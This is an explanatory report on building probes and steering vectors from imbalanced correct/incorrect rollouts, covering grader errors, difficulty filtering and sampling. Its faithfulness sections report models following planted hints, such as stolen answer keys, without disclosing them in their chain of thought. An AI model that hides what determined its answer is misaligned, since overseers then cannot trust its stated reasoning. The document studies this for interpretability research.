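# Selecting examples for probes and steering vectors when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails

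## What a contrast set is and why one outcome often dominates it

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and uses the last layer's output to produce the next word. Interpretability researchers study the numbers in between. Two common tools are the probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model's output, and the steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that a researcher adds to them during generation to change what the model does. To build either one, a researcher collects cases in which the model did one thing and cases in which it did another, such as correct and incorrect answers, and looks for differences in the model's internal numbers.

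A comparison needs enough examples of each outcome, and benchmarks often don't provide them, because a strong model answers nearly every question on an ordinary test correctly and a weak model fails nearly every question on a hard one. Researchers then look for harder questions, or for questions the model can only answer by reasoning in writing, and discard examples from the larger group until the two groups are the same size. These steps are sensible, but they change which questions the probe or vector comes from, and therefore what it represents.

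An item is one benchmark question, and a rollout is one complete response of the model to an item. Most models generate with some randomness, so the same item can yield both correct and incorrect rollouts. The item's pass rate is the probability that a rollout on it is correct, which researchers estimate by running the item several times. The outcome is the label that a rollout receives. A contrast set consists of the two groups of rollouts whose activations a researcher compares, and the minority class is the outcome with fewer examples. Some language-processing papers instead use "contrast set" for minimally edited test items. A chain of thought, or CoT, is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, while a direct answer comes without one. An item is CoT-dependent if the model's answer to it depends on the chain of thought, though researchers test for this in different ways.

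### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied three models in which each list has between 2,560 and 4,096 entries. One list, written h, can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A single rollout contains thousands of these points, so the researcher has to decide which layer to read and whether to use one token or an average over many.

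A linear probe assigns one weight to each entry of h, adds up the weighted entries and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and p is the predicted probability that the rollout is correct. Training starts from arbitrary weights. For each labelled rollout, the training program computes p and a penalty, which is −log p if the rollout was correct and −log(1 − p) if it was not, so a confident mistake receives a large penalty. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats. Afterwards the researcher scores the probe on rollouts not used in training.

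Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, followed this recipe with models that write long chains of thought. They cut each chain into chunks that end in an intermediate answer, took the last layer's activation at the last token of each chunk, and trained a classifier to predict whether that intermediate answer was right. They allowed the classifier an extra layer of its own, but for many of the models and datasets their search settled on the plain linear form. (Most of the intermediate answers from strong models were correct, so they also weighted the training penalty to compensate.)

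A steering vector comes from simpler arithmetic. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

v = (1/n₁) Σ h(correct) − (1/n₂) Σ h(incorrect)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts. This is the difference of means. If activations had only two entries, and correct rollouts averaged (3, 1) while incorrect ones averaged (1, 1), then v would be (2, 0): the classes differ along the first entry and agree on the second. During generation the researcher replaces h with h + αv at a chosen layer, token after token, with α setting the strength. Nguyen and colleagues first scaled v to length one and then tried strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5.

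*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a short argument for using a plain average when each prompt has a pair of responses, one showing the wanted behaviour and one not. If the same vector is added to every negative activation, the vector that brings them closest to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance, is the mean of the pairwise differences. This is because the mean of any set of numbers minimises the average squared distance to them. With complete pairs, that mean equals the difference of the two class means. Im and Li also compared four ways of building the vector on Llama-7B-Chat, across seven behaviours such as refusal and wealth seeking. In the multiple-choice tests, the mean of differences gave the highest accuracy on all seven (90% on refusal, against 80% for the runner-up, a vector taken from a trained classifier).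 These tests cover one older model, and the theorem concerns distances between activations rather than behaviour, but it explains why the difference of means is the usual starting point.

Im and Li's multiple-choice pairs also avoid the imbalance discussed in the rest of this report. Each pair consists of one question with two different answer letters appended, so there are as many positive examples as negative ones by construction. A researcher studying what happens inside a model when it makes a mistake has to use the model's own rollouts, and the model's behavior determines how many of those are correct. The nearest equivalent is a matched pair, a correct and an incorrect rollout on the same item, which exists only for items where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

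### The balance depends on the model and the benchmark together

Nguyen and colleagues measured the accuracy of their three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (academic subjects from law to physics), and BBH (reasoning tasks).

| Model | GPQA | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
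| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

No row or column is lopsided throughout. On GPQA, the two Gemma models are mostly wrong and Qwen is mostly right. Qwen on MMLU is the difficult case, because an accuracy of 0.94 on 500 items leaves only about 30 errors, whereas Gemma-3 4B would make about 155 on the same number. Whether MMLU is "too easy for probing" therefore depends on the model.

Larger and newer models show the same spread. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 300 MMLU questions and the 198-question GPQA Diamond subset. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 79.5% on MMLU and 49.2% on GPQA Diamond, a nearly even split between right and wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 91.9% and 88.9%, so even graduate-level science questions no longer produce a large class of errors for a model like that.

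The balance between correct and incorrect examples also depends on what is counted. Zhang and colleagues counted intermediate answers instead of whole rollouts. A chain of thought that ends correctly can pass through several wrong answers, but the share of correct answers still ranged widely, from 20.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions, to 84.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The smaller model reached 68.5% on MATH, and the larger one fell to 55.0% on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

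Prompt wording can also change the balance of correct and incorrect answers, even when the model and questions stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues added a cue to the prompt that pointed to a wrong option. When the cue was presented as what an automatic grader expected, Qwen's accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.94 to 0.54. When it was presented as an improper insider tip, Gemma-3 4B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 0.28 to 0.04, making correct answers rare.

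### When the behaviour itself becomes rare

Besides correctness, another outcome that interests safety researchers is whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it discloses the factors that determined the answer. The standard way to test this is with planted cues, more often called hints. In a 2025 test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, Anthropic inserted remarks such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]" and checked how often the chain of thought mentioned them. Among answers in which the model had used the hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%.

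That condition makes examples scarce. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a rollout counts as faithful if the hint changed the answer to the hinted option and the chain of thought says so, and as unfaithful if the chain of thought doesn't. Rollouts in which the answer didn't change belong to neither class. If a model follows the hint in 4% of 1,000 hinted rollouts, only 40 are usable, and at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's faithfulness rate of 25%, 10 of them are faithful and 30 unfaithful. If the model followed the hint half as often, there would be only five faithful examples.

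Newer Claude models still follow planted hints, but less often than the models in the 2025 test, and they resist wrong hints much better than right ones. The company's system cards (the reports that accompany each release) overstated the drop in hint use when they described such tests as no longer informative.

The decline is also not general. In Young's experiment every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the share of hinted rollouts in which the model switched to that answer ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. That top rate was up from 36.8% for QwQ-32B, an older model from the same developer, while in the DeepSeek family the rate fell from 41.2% for R1 to no more than 34% for V3.2-Speciale. Young's hints were more explicit than those of the 2025 test, which may have raised all of these rates. The kind of hint made more difference than the model did. Hints framed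 as stolen answer keys produced 3,232 switches across the 12 models, while reordering the options so that the hinted answer came first produced 186, about 3% of the roughly 6,000 attempts.

High accuracy also limits how many examples can come from hints that point to the right answer, because these hints can only change answers that were wrong to begin with. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 91.9% on 300 MMLU questions, which leaves about 24 questions where such a hint could change the answer.

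Nguyen and colleagues avoided part of this loss by keeping rollouts whether or not the model followed the cue, and sorting them only by whether the chain of thought mentioned it. This left between 41 and 242 training rollouts per class on GPQA. However, the contrast is looser, because some of the rollouts that don't mention the cue come from items where the cue made no difference, and leaving it out of those conceals nothing.

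### A benchmark of 1,000 items

An invented benchmark of 1,000 items illustrates the later choices. The model's pass rate is 0.98 on the 800 easy items and 0.70 on the 200 hard ones. The researcher collects one rollout per item.

| | Items | Pass rate | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 0.98 | 784 | 16 |
| Hard | 200 | 0.70 | 140 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.924 | 924 | 76 |

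These are expected counts. Chance alone would move the number of incorrect rollouts between about 61 and 91 in most repetitions.

The base rate is the share of an outcome in the population where the probe will be used. If that population looks like this benchmark, the base rate of incorrect rollouts is 7.6%, and a probe that labels every rollout correct is right 92.4% of the time without using the activations. Researchers therefore usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example (here, a correct rollout) above a randomly chosen negative one. A probe that gives every rollout the same score gets 0.5, which is chance, and perfect separation gets 1. On MATH, the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on an 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.84. Nguyen and colleagues, predicting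 whether a chain of thought mentions the cue, got 0.71 to 0.98 on MMLU and 0.61 to 0.70 on GPQA, but these values are somewhat too high because they picked the best layer on the test data. A good AUROC also does not guarantee a good steering vector. Across the four cues on GPQA, Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between a probe's AUROC and how well the steering vector worked.

The answers to three separate questions depend on the contrast set, and changing the set to improve one answer can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

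The invented benchmark has 76 minority examples, while each activation has thousands of entries. Sampling ten rollouts on each hard item would yield about 600 incorrect rollouts, but they would still come from the same 200 questions.

Of the 76 incorrect rollouts, 60 (79%) are on hard items, while 784 of the 924 correct ones (85%) are on easy items. A difference of means between these groups is therefore partly a difference between easy and hard questions. A probe that detected only whether an item is easy or hard, and gave every easy item the higher score, would have an AUROC of 0.82 on this benchmark, even though it contained no information about whether a particular rollout went wrong.

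Training and testing a probe on the 200 hard items shows how it performs on that population, where 30% of rollouts fail. On the full benchmark, the failure rate is 7.6% and most questions are easy, so a larger share of the probe's alarms will probably be false. The failure rate on questions from real users could be anything, and it can't be determined from the 1,000 benchmark items.

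## Labelling outcomes before any filtering

The counts of 924 correct and 76 incorrect rollouts on the invented benchmark depend on the researcher's choices to label rollouts instead of items, draw one rollout per item, and label every rollout, including any that stopped before reaching an answer. The counts also assume that the grader, the program or model that compares each final answer with the answer key, makes no mistakes. Real graders do make mistakes, and when one outcome is rare, a few mislabelled rollouts can make up a large share of the rollouts with that label.

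### Items, rollouts and sampling

A probe reads the activations of one rollout, so the rollout is usually the right unit to label. If the researcher instead labels each item by majority vote over many rollouts, items with pass rates of 0.70 and 0.98 both count as correct, and the invented benchmark has no incorrect items.

Rollouts labelled incorrect can fail in different ways. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sampled four rollouts on nearly all of 35,854 difficult mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then restarted the models from points along each incorrect rollout to see whether they could still reach a right answer. For some rollouts, the models almost never succeeded, even when restarted from the bare question. Other rollouts were recoverable until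 some step partway through, and a smaller group stayed recoverable to the end. On the 8B model, a probe trained on final correctness gave a score of 0.5 or more to 81% of the incorrect rollouts that became unrecoverable partway through, but to only 47% of those that stayed recoverable. The share of errors a probe catches therefore depends on the mix of failures in the incorrect class.

Nguyen and colleagues generated one greedy rollout per item, in which the model always took the most probable next token. This removes sampling randomness from comparisons between steered and unsteered runs, but it gives each item only one outcome, which rules out matched pairs. Sampling ten rollouts on every item of the invented benchmark would give about 760 incorrect rollouts out of 10,000, still 7.6%, but many items would have both outcomes. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026)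 drew six samples per scene from models that write a chain of thought before driving a car or moving a robot arm. They raised the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) because rollouts at the default setting were often near-duplicates.

Mixing greedy and sampled runs distorts the success rate in small samples. In Subhnil and colleagues' work, each set of eight restarts contained one greedy run and seven sampled runs. If a sampled run succeeds 10% of the time, the expected success rate for a set is 21% when the greedy run succeeds and 9% when it fails.

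### Grading errors collect in the smaller class

Most benchmark graders are sets of rules that extract a final answer and compare it with the key. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) names two difficulties: getting the model to write its answer in a form a program can parse, and recognising equal answers that look different. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the key to a probability question was 448/15625. The model wrote the equal decimal, 0.028672, and the rule-based grader rejected it. *TinyV* (2025) lists smaller mismatches, such as the spaces in "f(x) = 2 x" or a missing plus sign before infinity.

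The rule for extracting answers can change how many outputs are labelled correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same outputs. A strict rule that looked for a marked final answer counted 1,159 as correct, and taking the last number in the response gave 1,192. A looser set of patterns gave only 720, because it also picked up intermediate arithmetic.

If the grader on the invented benchmark wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, about 18 of the 924 correct rollouts are labelled incorrect. The incorrect class grows from 76 to 94 rollouts, and about a fifth of them are actually correct. If the grader also wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect answers, only one or two rollouts move the other way, which has little effect on a class of more than 900. The same error rate contaminates the incorrect class much more because the correct class is about twelve times as large.

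Published error rates suggest that 2% is optimistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of graders whose grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. On mathematics, rule-based graders almost never accepted wrong answers, but on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. If the grader rejected 7% of correct answers, the invented benchmark would have about 65 false errors, nearly as many as its 76 real ones.

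Using a language model as the grader can introduce the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. On 500 MATH problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* found that a rule-based grader wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Wrong acceptances remove real errors from the already small class of failures. Not all model graders are this lenient. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed almost perfectly with human graders.

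When a model nearly always fails, the main dangers are wrong answers that the grader accepts and, on multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses. Gemma-3 4B scored 0.28 on GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing would score 0.25. If the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four, it knows about 4% of the answers and guesses another 24% correctly. Six out of seven "correct" rollouts would then be guesses. Even though the grader made no mistake, a probe trained on these labels would have little knowledge to detect.

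### How mislabelled rollouts change the direction

The effect on a steering vector depends on which correct rollouts the grader rejects. Write A for the average activation of the correct rollouts it accepts, F for the average of the correct rollouts it rejects, and I for the average of the truly incorrect ones. With a fifth of the incorrect class mislabelled, the difference of means is

v = A − (0.8 I + 0.2 F) = 0.8 (A − I) + 0.2 (A − F)

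If the grader rejects correct rollouts at random, F equals A apart from sampling noise. The last term then disappears, and v is 0.8 times the vector that perfect labels would give, so it points the same way. However, the real difference is smaller relative to the sampling noise, and scaling v to length one doesn't change that, so the direction is somewhat less reliable.

Gupta and Joshi use a different measure of grader quality, J, which is 1 minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections. J is 0.98 for this grader, so its errors remove only 2% of the reward signal in reinforcement learning. J uses error rates within the true classes, whereas the difference of means compares the labelled classes and weights them equally whatever their size. The 18 mislabelled rollouts in a class of 94 therefore reduce the difference of means by about 20%.

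Grading errors tied to answer format distort the vector more, because F then differs from A in a consistent way. Suppose activations have two entries, the first tracking correctness and the second tracking whether the answer is a decimal. Accepted correct rollouts average (3, 1) and real errors average (1, 1), so the true difference is (2, 0). The grader also rejects correct answers written as decimals, which average (3, 6). If these make up a fifth of the rollouts labelled incorrect, that class averages (1.4, 2) and v becomes (1.6, −1). Steering with v would push the model towards whatever the first entry represents, but also away from decimals.

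Collecting more rollouts reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove this format component. A test set labelled by the same grader won't reveal it either, because recognising decimals raises the probe's score on that set.

Several findings suggest that real errors are more like this than like random ones. *General-Reasoner* (2025) sampled 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct and found that a rule-based grader agreed on only 22.2% of them on average, though Gemini's own mistakes account for part of the gap. Disagreement was most common for lists and free text, and it also occurred on multiple-choice questions when the model wrote out the option instead of its letter. Error rates can also depend on difficulty. In Gupta and Joshi's review, one grader that worked without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

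Grading mistakes also repeat within an item. One of the reviewed studies found a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures across eight rollouts per question, though shared difficulty may account for part of it. In the extreme case, a wrong answer key causes every correct rollout on an item to be marked incorrect, so the item appears to have a pass rate near zero. Sampling more rollouts repeats the mistake, and a later search for hard items will tend to keep such items.

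### Correcting the labels or dropping the questions

Subhnil and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in their own data after training their probes. The grader marked some yes/no answers wrong because the model wrote "true" or "false". It also rejected answers to true-or-false questions whose answer key was a letter. It labelled as incorrect a further 2,853 rollouts from the 4B model and 2,994 from the 8B model because it couldn't parse them.

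Correcting the yes/no and letter labels changed the main results very little. On the 8B model, the share of errors the probe missed fell from 0.797 to 0.779 for problems beyond the model's ability, and from 0.815 to 0.800 for rollouts that went wrong partway. The probe's AUROC rose by at most 0.004. Removing the unparsed rollouts also didn't change the general pattern.

Removing every problem with a yes/no or letter answer lost far more data, taking out 47% of the incorrect 4B rollouts. Most of these were probably labelled correctly, so the researchers were discarding real errors along with false ones. The interval around one of their main comparisons widened from 0.012–0.064 to 0.009–0.085, which now included 0.08, the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count. Fixing the grading rule and regrading everything keeps those examples. Dropping a whole answer format is a useful check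 on whether the result depends on that format, but as a way to clean labels it discards many correctly labelled examples.

A separate experiment on the same data was more sensitive to labels. The researchers took one incorrect rollout per problem and trained a classifier to separate problems beyond the model's ability from those where it had gone wrong partway. Because of the grading mistakes, some of the chosen rollouts may not have failed. The doubtful cases made up 20.3% of problems for the 8B model, about the same share as in the invented benchmark, and 13.6% for the 4B model. Removing the affected problems at 8B lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.721 to 0.700, but the best baseline that ignored activations fell further, from 0.666 to 0.617. Perhaps the baselines were partly predicting grading mistakes, since the wording of a question shows whether it expects a yes or no. The removed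 problems may also have included some that were easy to recognise as too hard, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Behaviours detected by keywords

Many steering vectors concern behaviours that have no answer key, such as a model stopping to check its work. Researchers often detect these behaviours by searching the chain of thought for words like "wait" or "verify". Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this method is in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They found 541 paragraphs with these keywords in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 MATH problems. They then restarted the model ten times from the text just before each paragraph and counted how often the behaviour reappeared.

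The behaviour reappeared in fewer than eight of the ten attempts for 93.3% of the paragraphs, and never for 54%. The average rate was 0.167. Zhuang and colleagues treat the activation at each paragraph as the sum of a shared behaviour direction, present only when the model is committed to the behaviour, plus context and noise. Under that assumption, averaging all 541 paragraphs keeps about a sixth of the behaviour signal. Their stability filter kept only the 36 paragraphs that reached at least eight out of ten. These had an average rate of about 0.9, which gives 5.4 times as much signal as averaging all the paragraphs.

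They then steered against each vector to make the model reflect less, and measured accuracy on 500 test problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Vector built from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.182 |
| All 541 paragraphs | 0.426 |
| 36 chosen at random (average of five sets) | 0.425 |
| 36 most stable | 0.496 |

A stricter threshold of nine out of ten left too few paragraphs, which lowered accuracy again. The gain from filtering is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same 500 problems.

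If random noise were what limited the full vector, cutting 541 examples to a random 36 should have made it noticeably worse, but it didn't. A consistent difference in context between keyword paragraphs and the rest would fit better, because it stays the same size in a random subset and shrinks relative to the behaviour signal when that signal grows. The stable paragraphs may also occur in different places in the reasoning.

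Using this filter on correct and incorrect answers would be a mistake. A keyword is only a sign of the behaviour, so regeneration gives some evidence about whether the behaviour was present, but a wrong answer is wrong even if the next nine attempts are right. On the invented benchmark, an item with a pass rate of 0.70 has about a 0.2% probability of failing eight or more times out of ten. Regenerating from the question and keeping only stable failures would therefore remove nearly all the real errors. Rollouts marked wrong because of a faulty answer key would remain, because the grader rejects the right answer every time.

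### Truncated, unparsed and incoherent output

Researchers cap the length of a rollout, and graders generally mark a rollout that reaches the cap as incorrect because it usually has no final answer. Zhuang and colleagues' unsteered model scored 0.182 on the 500 problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 0.608 with a limit of 4,096, which is 409 incorrect answers at the short limit and 196 at the long one. With the long limit, the model solved more than half of the problems that were marked incorrect at the short one. A probe trained on the short rollouts could therefore do well by detecting long solutions.

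Raising the limit and rerunning the affected rollouts is the best remedy where computing time allows. Some output will still be unusable, because models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the limit or produce broken text. Before labelling their dataset of driving and robot reasoning, Karnik and colleagues discarded rollouts that were empty, too short, too long or repetitive, or that contained malformed tokens or non-Latin script. They argue that a broken rollout contains no claim about the scene, so it can't be labelled correct, and that labelling it incorrect would train the monitor to detect incoherent text instead of bad reasoning. They also dropped rollouts that their judge, a vision-language model, marked as unclear. Their monitor reads images and text instead of the policy's activations, but the argument applies equally to a probe, which could easily learn to detect repeated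 text.

Nguyen and colleagues similarly removed looping or incoherent rollouts, which left between 392 and 500 of the original 448 or 500 items per setting. Their judge could extract an answer letter from 97.3% of responses, and they calculated accuracy on only those. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a grading rule that abstains when it finds several final numbers or an expression it can't parse.

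Excluding these rollouts from both classes can change the mix of questions and shrink the minority class further, because long and broken output is probably more common on hard items. A monitor in use will also receive truncated and looping responses, and its users may want to know about them. A simple length or repetition check can catch most of these without using activations. The researcher should therefore give them a third label, such as "no valid answer", and report how many there are in total and in each group of items, instead of silently deleting them.

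### Auditing the minority class by hand

The minority class is small, so a person can often read all of it. Reading the 94 rollouts labelled incorrect on the invented benchmark might take an afternoon.

1. Save the full response for each rollout, along with the extracted answer, the answer key and the reason generation stopped. Mix in about 100 rollouts from the majority class and hide all the labels, so that the reader doesn't expect every answer to be wrong.
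2. Assign each rollout to one category: correct, incorrect, faulty answer key, no valid answer, or unclear. For the correct ones that the grader rejected, note the format of the answer.
3. Ask a second person to grade the unclear cases and a sample of the others. A second model can help find disagreements, but its verdicts need checking too. When Karnik and colleagues had another model regrade a random 100-scene subset, their monitor caught 71.2% of the incorrect reasoning, compared with 86.4% on the full test set under the original judge.
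4. Count the mistakes by item as well as by rollout. Eighteen false errors from 18 questions are a different problem from 18 that come from two faulty answer keys.
5. Correct the grading rule or the key, then regrade every rollout in both classes. Changing only the labels that someone happened to read leaves the same mistake everywhere else.
6. Rebuild the probe or vector with the corrected labels and compare it with the original. A large change in direction suggests that the mistakes followed a pattern such as answer format.

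If the minority class is too large to read in full, a random sample of 100 gives a rough estimate of how much of it is mislabelled. Finding 20 mislabelled rollouts would imply a true share between about 12% and 28%. In the majority class, even if a sample of 100 rollouts labelled correct contains no wrong answers, the error rate could still be up to about 3%. Across 906 rollouts, that would be 27 wrong answers labelled correct, more than a third of the 76 real errors.

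## Filtering by difficulty

Even with correct labels, the researcher with the invented benchmark has only 76 incorrect rollouts and 924 correct ones. The researcher could get more incorrect rollouts by dropping the 800 easy items and sampling the hard ones more, but the rollouts used to identify the hard items depend partly on chance.

Researchers mostly use one of five rules. They keep items that the model failed once, items whose observed pass rate falls within a band, items with both correct and incorrect rollouts, items that another model fails, or items that the model has shown it can solve. The last rule, called a competence filter, removes hard items rather than easy ones. The table shows the results of applying the four rules based on the model's own rollouts to the invented benchmark.

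| Rule | Easy items kept (of 800) | Hard items kept (of 200) | Pass rate in the rollouts used for selection | Pass rate in new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed its only rollout | 16 | 60 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 3 to 8 correct out of 10 | 13 | 170 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Both outcomes in 10 | 146 | 194 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| At least 2 correct out of 4 | 800 | 183 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

### Failing once is partly bad luck

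The model failed these 76 items once, partly because of their difficulty and partly by chance. If the researcher runs the model on them again, it should succeed on 16 × 0.98 = 15.7 of the easy items and 60 × 0.70 = 42 of the hard ones, which is about 58 out of 76, or 76%. The pass rate of zero on the first run therefore makes the items look much harder than they are.

This is regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result that depends partly on chance will on average be less extreme the next time. The rule did find harder items, since 79% of those it kept are hard, compared with 20% of the benchmark. But the kept items' true pass rate is much closer to the benchmark's 0.924 than to zero. On the rerun, the model will also fail about 58 of the 924 items it got right the first time, so the total number of failures stays at 76.

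Testing a steering vector only on items the model previously failed can make a useless vector look effective. Suppose a researcher adds a vector during generation, reruns the 76 failed items, and finds that 58 are now correct. A vector with no effect would give the same result. To measure the vector's effect, the researcher has to rerun the same items without it and compare the two reruns.

The size of the problem varies between models and settings. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, compared two identical runs of one model, which agreed on 276 of 284 results (97%). Two runs on the invented benchmark would agree only about 88% of the time. But if a model makes few errors, even eight changed results could be a noticeable share of them.

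### Selecting on one set of rollouts and labelling on another

The remedy is to keep the rollouts that choose the items separate from the rollouts that supply the outcomes:

1. Run the model on every item and apply the difficulty rule to these rollouts.
2. Generate new rollouts on the items that remain, with the same prompt and sampling settings.
3. Take the labels and pass rates from the new rollouts only.

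Ten new rollouts on each of the 76 failed items would give 760 rollouts, of which about 183 would be incorrect. Including the first run, the total is 1,760 rollouts. Spreading that many evenly over the whole benchmark would give about 134 incorrect rollouts, so the filter helps, but by much less than one would expect from a pass rate of zero. All 183 incorrect rollouts would also come from the same 76 questions.

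The failures from the first run are real, and a researcher short of examples may want to keep them, but they don't represent the selected items fairly. Of the 76 original failures, 16 are on easy items, compared with about three of the 183 new ones. Pooling the first run with a single rerun would also give the selected items a pass rate of 38%, half the true figure.

A researcher who already has ten rollouts per item doesn't need to generate more. They can select items using the first five rollouts and label them with the other five, then swap the two halves and combine the results. In each pass, the rollouts used to label an item are separate from those used to select it.

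More rollouts give a better estimate of each item's pass rate, but they don't increase the number of questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives an extreme case. If a model gives identical answers on every rerun, the reruns contain no new information, yet a test that treats them as independent will produce a smaller and smaller p-value as reruns are added.

### Pass-rate bands and mixed outcomes

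A pass-rate band uses more information than a single failure. If the researcher runs each item ten times and keeps those with three to eight correct rollouts, nearly all the easy items disappear, because a model with a pass rate of 0.98 rarely fails twice in ten attempts. The band also loses about 30 of the 200 hard items, mostly ones on which the model happened to succeed nine or ten times. Regression to the mean is smaller, from 0.67 to 0.72, because chance has less effect over ten rollouts. The disadvantage is that the method requires 10,000 rollouts before any relabelling.

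Mixed-outcome selection is looser and keeps any item with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* to study whether an early mistake in a chain of thought leads to a wrong answer. They sampled 64 chains of thought from each of two models on each of the 60 questions from AIME 2024 and 2025. The rule kept 38 of the 60 questions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 37 for Qwen3-8B.

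Dropping the other questions makes sense for this purpose, because a question whose chains all end correctly can't show whether a bad first step makes a wrong answer more likely. For the questions they kept, Liao and colleagues cut each chain off after its first step, had the model answer from that alone, and compared this early answer with the final one. Final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the early answer was wrong.

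Difficulty could explain some of that gap, because a hard question tends to produce both bad first steps and bad final answers. The researchers also split the questions into three bands by pass rate. The drop was 43% in the hardest band and 33% in the easiest, so difficulty doesn't explain all of it, though the bands are wide enough for some differences in difficulty to remain within each. The finding covers fewer than 40 competition questions per model, and none that the model always or never solved.

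The number of rollouts is part of the rule, because nearly any item will eventually produce both outcomes. On the invented benchmark, the same rule selects very different sets:

| Rollouts per item | Easy items with both outcomes | Hard items with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 84 |
| 4 | 62 | 150 |
| 10 | 146 | 194 |
| 64 | 580 | 200 |

Most of the selected items are hard with two rollouts per item, but about three quarters are easy with 64. At that point, the rule removes little besides the easy items on which the model happened never to fail. "Mixed outcomes" therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how many rollouts each item received.

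Mixed-outcome selection preserves the minority class. With ten rollouts per item, it keeps nearly all of the 760 incorrect rollouts and drops about 6,600 correct ones, which raises the incorrect share from 7.6% to 22%. It also weakens the link between outcome and difficulty. A probe that detected only whether an item is easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.64 on the selected rollouts, down from 0.82 on the full benchmark. Difficulty still predicts the outcome because easy items contribute many more correct rollouts than incorrect ones. Matched pairs would prevent this imbalance.

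### What reinforcement learning found about dropping uniform items

Reinforcement learning researchers have used mixed-outcome selection on a much larger scale. *DAPO* (2025), which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, made it a standard part of training reasoning models under the name "dynamic sampling". DAPO samples a group of responses to each prompt (16 in its experiments), gives each one a reward for correctness, and calculates how much better or worse it was than the rest of its group:

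advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 responses are correct, or all 16 are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. DAPO drops such prompts and keeps sampling others until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any component. However, the researchers added it last, and the gain might have been different if they had added the components in another order.

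Later work found drawbacks to filtering by difficulty. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports that filling each batch took up to three to nine times as many samples. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed number of responses per prompt, very hard and very easy prompts rarely produce both correct and incorrect responses, so filtering concentrates training on a narrow range of medium difficulty. It proposes sampling more responses on the harder prompts. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that samples in stages until a correct response appears and, if none does, reuses an earlier correct response to the same prompt.

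Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the method helps throughout training. In the experiments in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that training went better without dynamic sampling. The paper suggests that the filter can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave the inferior ones. That explanation doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops all of a prompt's responses together, but the measured decline may still be real.

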